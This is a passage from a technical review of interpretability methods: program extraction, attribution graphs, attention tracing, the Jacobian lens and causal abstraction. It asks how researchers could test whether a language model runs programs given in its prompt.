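The program for copying a string with no repeated tokens is an induction head. Its matching step uses a general test for equality, so it has the blank that the toy network of Christensen and Smith lacked. Like any induction head, it is an interpreter only in the limited sense that it looks up pairs supplied by the prompt. The researchers trained each network on a single task, so none had to determine the operation from its prompt. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though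 it may contain smaller ones.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, redesigned the network to make extraction easier. In their Discrete Transformer, the running vector is a list of separate variables, and each layer appends new variables to it instead of adding to the old ones. By the end of training, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small feed-forward network typically combines just two variables. The extraction has three steps:

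1. Compare each head's attention on test data with two patterns: looking back a fixed distance, and picking the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. Search for a formula that fits the inputs and outputs of each feed-forward network.
3. Follow the connections back from the output and assemble the parts into Python code.

For instance, the method recovered the rule for whether the last two bits differ. Zhang and colleagues report that the method does about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks on tasks both can handle, and also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values.

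Despite the paper's title, the method uses the weights mainly to find how the parts connect, and it finds what each part does by watching it run. The extracted programs are also fixed routines. Neither attention pattern covers looking up an item by its name or address. Giannou's machine uses this kind of lookup to fetch each instruction, and an induction head uses it to find a match. If a Discrete Transformer learned to run programs from its prompt, the extraction method would need at least one more pattern to describe how it did so.

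### Larger models and trained interpreters

Researchers have applied parameter decomposition to a complete language model of 67 million weights and to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, but only to single matrices from models with billions of weights. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned translations between their activations. Changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type then changed the ordinary model's output in the same way. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

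None of these papers applies its method to a network trained to run arbitrary programs. The MicroPy interpreter would be a natural choice for parameter decomposition because it is slightly smaller than the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed and encodes positions in the same way, although its greater depth could make the task harder. It is less suited to RASP decompilation, which doesn't yet handle this position encoding. That method has also worked best on networks that generalize to inputs longer than those in training, and nobody has tested whether the MicroPy interpreter does.

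If a decomposition has recovered the interpreter, the number of pieces in use should level off as the decomposition covers more programs, because all MicroPy programs consist of the same few types of step. Deleting the pieces for one type, such as looking up a variable, should break that step in every program that uses it and leave other steps intact. The same pieces should also work when a program's variables are renamed. Even then, different pieces would matter at different steps, and the current method uses the network's activations to identify them.

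## Reading a single run from the activations

An attribution graph is a diagram of a network's run on one prompt. Its nodes are the internal features active on the prompt, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues drew similar graphs with pieces of the weights as nodes.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because single neurons make poor nodes, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. It has millions of features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. People can describe many features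 in words, such as "in an acronym".

Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular run, so the researchers adjust the replacement model to each prompt:

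1. Run the original model and record its attention weightings and the factors it uses to normalise vectors.
2. Freeze both at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and position, add a constant that corrects whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

On this prompt, the adjusted model's output matches the original's exactly. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold, so the input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s,

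input to t = Σ aₛ wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the combined strength of all the paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Each term is one arrow. The researchers trace the arrows back from the output and discard nodes with little influence, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, so they group similar features to make a readable diagram.

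In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and from those features to "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model had to build the acronym from the prompt.

The matching output doesn't prove that the graph has the right mechanism, because the correction terms guarantee a match even when the features are poor. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and found that the effects generally followed the arrows, with some deviations. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open software library for finding circuits of this kind, tested on models with up to 14 billion weights.

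### What frozen attention leaves out

In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph holds fixed. A graph with frozen attention shows what the OV circuits moved between positions, but not why the QK circuits selected those positions.

When a model runs an in-context program, the most important step is often an attention head's selection of which tokens to attend to. On "f doubles; f(5)=", a graph might show information from "doubles" reaching the final position and promoting 10. The graph could look the same whether the head's rule is to attend to the definition of f or to any definition. These rules give different results only when the prompt also defines another function, such as g.

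Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues use an example of induction to illustrate the problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" straight to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how the model found it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had already called this the core remaining problem in understanding attention in *Progress on Attention*. Their example was a multiple-choice question, where all the interesting logic lies in choosing which option to attend to.

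### Explaining where a head attends

The repair starts from the formula for an attention score, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. If each residual stream vector is a sum of features, with directions v and activations a, the score is also a sum:

score(i, j) = Σ a_q a_k (v_qᵀ W_QK v_k) + terms for biases and errors.

Here q indexes the features at the position doing the reading, and k indexes the features at the position it might read from. Each term is one feature pair's contribution to the score. Bushnaq and colleagues split scores similarly, but by pieces of the query and key weights instead of by features.

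Researchers also need to know which heads each arrow passed through. In the original graphs, an arrow could pass through chains of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features, on the residual stream at every layer. Each arrow then crosses only one layer, and its strength can be divided among that layer's heads. However, arrows through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

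For "Aunt Sally", they found two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads read from "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that precede names. "Sally" then carries the information that it is the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. They find "Sally" and copy it.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where they entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads, so the OV circuits could still copy "Sally" if the heads attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. The intervention covered 3–10% of the model's heads, partly because other heads compensated. When the researchers froze the attention of those other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

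These steps have the same structure as an ordinary induction circuit, but the match depends on what the words mean. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" contributed separately from the match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. A made-up word would not provide the second kind of match. The graph therefore shows how Haiku found these names, but not whether it has a general rule that would work for any symbol a prompt defines.

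The method can also correct a plausible guess about intermediate values. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku judges whether 18+5=23 by computing the sum and comparing it with the stated answer. Instead, some heads respond when the stated answer and the second number fit together, and others when they clash. For example, features on "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 fit with "5" and clash with "6". The same heads help to judge whether a banana is yellow, and replacing "yellow" with "red" in their queries changed the answer from yes to no. A correct "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the model computed the sum.

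Since positions compete for attention, a head may attend to one position only because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers have to look for such effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left aside the effect of position, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts. Error terms can also hide the start of a computation. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's attention to a "correct answer" feature on the right option, but could not fully trace how the model had identified that option as correct.

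### Different wordings, different signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace attention without training a second network. Their method, ACC++, splits each head's QK matrix into pairs of directions,

W_QK = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ,

so that the head compares what is written along uₖ at one position with what is written along vₖ at another. Each combination of an earlier component and one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to a chosen position falls below a threshold, then traces the heads that sent those signals in the same way. It measures attention after the softmax, so it takes the competition between positions into account. But it can't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to send a signal.

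Researchers applied ACC++ to sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two groups according to which name comes first, even though the task is the same in either order. In Pythia-160M, they group by smaller differences in wording, such as whether the sentence starts with "While" or "Then".

One head in GPT-2 copies the right name whether it comes first or second, but uses different signals to find it in each case. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, and they are only suggestive. In a test of whether a label fits the signal's strongest examples better than random ones, 63% of signals passed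 in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues also gave the task to a multilingual model, mGPT, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused many components across languages, but often with signals specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree was 0.88, but this is based on only six language pairs.

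### Whether the differences are real

Two circuits can look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which a model sees A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the task's tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three per model for each condition, by removing connections one at a time when doing so barely changed the output.

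The table shows how much the circuits overlap, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. It also shows the result of adding the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five.

| Model size | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy gain, own condition | Accuracy gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
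| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 points | 10 points |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 points | 28 points |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 points | 43 points |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 points | 49 points |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 points | 73 points |

Circuits from different frequency bands differ slightly more than circuits from the same band. But connections that appear specific to rare tokens help almost as much with common tokens. Most of the variation seems to arise because the model has several workable routes and the extraction method keeps different ones each time. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

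Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, rather than only the selected connections. In the largest model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. It made these connections look nearly sufficient on their own, which hid that different sets of additional connections could complete the circuit equally well.

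To check that they could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Six networks passed a separate check that the two rules used different components. In those six, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

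These results don't overturn those from ACC++, because changing the order of names alters a prompt's structure in a way that using rarer tokens doesn't. The copying study also records only which components connect, so it could miss different signals passing through the same connection. Franco and colleagues don't report transferring signals between prompts. If GPT-2 finds the name in two ways, inserting the "second item" signal into the head's query when the right name comes first should make the head favour the wrong name.

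### Traces and compiled programs

Partial evaluation, a technique from software, helps explain what we can learn from a graph of one prompt. It takes a program with two inputs, fixes one of them, and does in advance all the work that depends only on that input. If the program is an interpreter and the fixed input is a script, the result is a compiled version of the script. For example, if the script is "if x is odd, add 1; then halve", an interpreter has to read and decode each instruction. The compiled version only checks whether x is odd, adds 1 if necessary, and halves the result, and it does this correctly for every x.

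An execution trace fixes both p and x. For x = 6, the trace goes from 6 to 3, which doesn't show what the program does with odd numbers or whether it halved 6 or subtracted 3. An attribution graph is more like this trace than like the compiled program, because its frozen attention and active features depend on both p and x. The graph also records causes, so it might distinguish halving from subtracting. But it is less complete than a software trace, because pruning removes small contributions and the correction terms are unexplained.

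In one sense, a transformer carries out partial evaluation. If p comes before x, the causal mask prevents positions in p from attending to x. The network can therefore compute the keys and values for p once and reuse them for every x, as language-model software routinely does to save time. These stored vectors are the network's specialised form of the program, but they aren't readable, because the rest of the network still has to interpret them.

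Tracing many values of x under the same p would bring researchers closer to a readable version. With the script above, the graphs for odd and even numbers should fall into two groups, which would reveal the branch. Parts common to every graph would belong to either the program or the interpreter, and tracing other programs with the same x would help separate the two. Researchers would need to test whether differences between graphs affect the answer, since the copying experiments show that they may not. Researchers could also miss a branch that none of their inputs trigger.

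### Reading intermediate values as words

A large graph is a slow way to find a single intermediate value. In July 2026, Anthropic published a quicker method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to the residual stream at one position would affect the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation h, they compute

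softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

where W_U is the matrix that normally converts the final vector into logits. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer, rather than the swap inserting the new answer along with the new word.

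The lens can also show several steps of a computation. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. Patching experiments confirmed that these layers mattered for the corresponding steps.

About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare them to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for information that many processes in the brain can use at once, but take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Part of their evidence for the comparison is that one swap can affect many operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with sixteen such operations,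 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

#### What fails without the workspace

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a range of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They spared words that the model was likely to output next, so that the test targeted its internal reasoning. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions. Where they changed, the model often gave a generic continuation instead of one that fitted the context.

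The model's ability to judge sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions was almost unaffected. Its performance on translation, summarising, analogies and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems was affected much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then keep intermediate values in the text.

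The same information can be inside or outside the workspace depending on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no character counts. When asked for the length of a line, it gave the right number, and the count appeared in the lens. The model also doesn't necessarily use information that appears in the lens. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text, but swapping it for "French" affected only the naming task.

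The researchers suggest that models use the workspace when they have to pass an intermediate value to an operation that the context specifies. Running an in-context program often requires this. But they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear, and they can't yet predict whether a new task will use the workspace.

For "f adds 2; g doubles; g(f(5))=", the lens could help distinguish two ways of reaching 14. If the model adds first, 7 should appear in the middle layers, and swapping it for 8 should change the answer to 16. If it doubles first, 10 should appear, and swapping it for 11 should change the answer to 15. A failed swap would be hard to interpret, because swaps worked poorly on number words, perhaps because the models represent small numbers in some other way. The lens also covers only concepts with single-token names, and it lists them without showing how they are related.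 If both 7 and 10 appeared, the list alone wouldn't show which was f(5).

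## Testing an explanation of an in-context computation

A network's activations can contain a value such as 7 without the network using it to produce the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear case in small transformers that read digits of numbers in different bases. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The network has to return

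⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 29, B = 3 and D = 2 the answer is 0, because 29 in base 3 is 1002.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks, which averaged 99.8% on combinations of N and B that were absent from training. They then used linear probes to look for the values in the formula, measuring each probe by R², the share of a value's variation that the probe accounts for.

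| Value | In the example | Best R² | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 9 | 1.00 | Position of D, layer 0 |
| N / B^D | 3.22 | 0.96 | Position of D, layer 2 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 3 | 0.96 | Position of D, layer 2 |
| Answer | 0 | 0.94 | Output position, layer 9 |

The intermediate values were already fairly easy to decode before training, when the networks couldn't do the task at all. So the networks may not be doing a textbook calculation in the right order, even though this looks like one.

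To find out what the output positions use, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that these positions read from D's position with those from another prompt, in every layer. If the output positions read ⌊N / B^D⌋ there, replacements from a prompt with N = 40 would supply 4 instead of 3, and the answer would change from 0 to 1. The answer never changed when the other prompt differed only in N or only in B. When the other prompt differed only in D, the network gave that prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The output positions therefore get from D's position which digit to return, but no information about N or B that affects the answer.

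A search for a smaller circuit found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. The circuit kept about a fifth of the candidate connections and still scored 93%. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the network may still compute 9 and 3 there. Their result therefore rules out only one route for the textbook calculation. This is also a milder case than the hidden Markov study, where OLMo-2-1B's predictions didn't follow the belief in its activations at all.

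### Several circuits for one behaviour

Causal tests can also support more than one explanation. A toy example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, is small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six with ⊕. Most of the terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

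Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 give the right output on every input. Five of those are minimal, meaning that no smaller part of them also works. One is the first component alone, which passes on x₂. The other four are pairs that compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), and so use x₁ even though the answer doesn't depend on it. Testing inputs and outputs can't distinguish these five subsets. Ablating components one at a time doesn't help either, because removing any of the first five components from the full network breaks it, even though the first component is enough by itself. A similar ambiguity may explain why extraction methods keep finding different circuits for the same copying task.

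*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits. Sun and Toneva therefore test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. If two models share an algorithm, each model's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. The score is 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two models and 0 if it always can.

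The score was calibrated on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. For models completing "John gave the drink to" with the right name, it averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method depends on having a good circuit to start from, but a similar comparison within one model could help show whether it uses the same routine for "f adds 2" and "f adds 3".

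### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, so in the toy example they would choose the first component. In larger networks, finding the smallest circuit can be very hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses several versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of feed-forward layers.

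| Task | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most k neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that produce another input's output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a working circuit of any size, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |

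For an NP-complete problem, proposed solutions can be checked quickly, but no method can find solutions quickly in every case unless P = NP. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder still, because even checking a circuit means ruling out failures on all untested inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit is allowed to be slightly larger than the smallest.

The last problem in the table is easy because one can remove neurons in a fixed order and use binary search to find where the output changes. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the search guarantees only that one neuron in the circuit it finds is essential, so the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits do well at this easier problem, which would explain why their results often look good on the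 data used to find them and then fail on other data.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out success on the networks people train. Programs called SAT solvers can often solve large instances of satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, and researchers could translate the NP-complete versions of circuit discovery into it. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but encourage researchers to look for such structure.

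Hadad and colleagues show that some guarantees can extend beyond a list of tested inputs. They use verification software to prove that a circuit matches an image model over a continuous region of inputs, such as every small alteration of a given picture. Circuits found by sampling failed under tiny alterations. The important changes to an in-context program are larger, though. Replacing "f adds 2" with "f doubles" makes a different program, and a proof about prompts close to the first may not cover the second.

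### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm instead of a single value or component. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers pair each variable in the algorithm with part of the network, then check that changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model answers "f adds 2; g doubles; g(f(5))=" by first computing u = f(5) = 7. In a second prompt, "f adds 2; g triples; g(f(9))=", u is 11 and the answer is 33. Using the second u in the first calculation gives 2 × 11 = 22. If some part of the activations holds u, copying that part from the second run into the first should make the model answer 22. An answer of 33 would suggest that the part held the final answer, and an answer of 14 would suggest that the swap had no effect.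 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the model gives the answer that the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

The part of the network that holds u is rarely a distinct set of neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent u. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

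#### Maps that are too powerful

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, some map perfectly aligns a network with any algorithm that solves the same task, so passing this test doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the activation, computes what the algorithm would do after a swap, and returns an activation that makes the network do the same. For example, a network that computes 2x + 4 would pass as one that adds 2 and then doubles, however it computes the result.

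The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but their experiments also included untrained networks. On a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of items are equal, a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy with the most complex map. Untrained Pythia models reached 100% on sentences like "Kristi gave it to", which they could not complete correctly. The trained map must have supplied much of the computation itself. Such maps aren't always easy to find, since accuracy stayed near 50% for another algorithm even with a complex map.

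The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly when the model learned the task. But this restriction could miss a variable that a network uses, because it assumes that networks store such variables along fixed directions in their activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a variable stored any other way in a pretrained large language model, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. In the transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on regression, however, nonlinear probes recovered the fitted coefficients better than linear ones did.

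#### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In a numerical version of the paper's thought experiment, an activation has one number for the gender of a sentence's subject and another for whether the subject is singular or plural. The model ignores the first number and outputs "is" if the second is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so both take "is".

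Replacing the component of the man's activation along the direction (1, 1) with the woman's gives (0, 1), and the model outputs "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −3), and the model outputs "is". Both results fit the false hypothesis that women take plural verbs. The swaps change the output because the direction combines a coordinate that differs between the two prompts with another that controls the output.

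Running the model normally is enough to reject this hypothesis, since the model still uses "is" after "the woman". A false algorithm is more likely to mislead when it also gives the right answers. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the researchers found such spurious features using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High accuracy on swaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes further checks, such as changing several variables at once, but acknowledges that a complex enough contrived map could still pass.

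### Testing on programs set aside in advance

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but draws a different conclusion from it. The paper argues that a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation, because a good explanation also predicts what happens in new cases. For example, if a child uses a general rule for sameness to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the same rule should work on pairs of arrows.

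An experiment in the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues supports this approach. When they trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match with the algorithm broke down. A map that had only memorised how to produce the right outputs would fail this way.

For a learned interpreter, the new cases have to include new programs. Suppose a researcher studies prompts that add constants from 1 to 20, and finds a circuit that seems to explain them. Testing it on new inputs with the same constants can't distinguish twenty stored routines from one routine with an adjustable constant. Testing it on constants from 21 to 30 can, provided the model can add them. A fuller test would go as follows:

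1. Set some programs aside before starting, including some that rename the symbols or combine familiar operations in unfamiliar ways.
2. Find an explanation using the other programs, and then stop changing it.
3. Use it to predict the model's outputs on the programs set aside, without running the model.
4. Predict what particular ablations or patches will do to those outputs.
5. Run the model and compare, paying special attention to its errors.

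A model's errors are more informative than its correct answers, which are too easy to predict. If a model gets 90 of 100 new programs right, someone who knows nothing about how it works can predict 90 of its outputs by giving the correct answer every time. A good explanation should predict which ten programs the model gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives. The interventions in step 4 are also necessary, because two mechanisms can give the same outputs on every program, as the five circuits in the toy network do.

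#### Evidence that comes close

The work on in-context regression comes closest to passing this test. In that work, the program is the data to be fitted. Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained layer with gradient descent on 10,000 new problems, each of which was therefore a new program. Their explanations also reproduced the networks' errors on unusually large inputs and on an unfamiliar prompt format. However, all these programs specify much the same computation and differ mainly in their numbers.

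The rules found in the algebra network also work on some unfamiliar structures, but they don't explain all of its accuracy. Muşat and colleagues' tables for induction heads in small networks cover any list of pairs. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket closing predicted errors correctly, but it describes a fixed routine rather than an interpreter.

Explanations of in-context computation in large language models have passed only parts of the test. Function-vector heads matter for tasks that Yin and Steinhardt didn't use to find them, but knowing this isn't enough to predict what the model will answer. Todd and colleagues built vectors for new tasks from the vectors for old ones. Some worked and others failed, so their account of how tasks combine is at best incomplete.

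Most of the other evidence applies only to the programs that researchers studied. An attribution graph describes one prompt, and interventions on that prompt can confirm the graph without showing that the same mechanism would run a different program. Gao and colleagues traced a circuit for looking up a variable's type, but it only had to handle a variable called "current". A probe that decodes an intermediate value on many programs covers more cases, but the digit-reading networks show that it can succeed on all of them without identifying anything the output depends on.

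*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables inside language models. These variables helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Changing the currency leaves the procedure the same, so a test of an interpreter would also have to change the procedure, for instance by asking whether the price lies outside the range.
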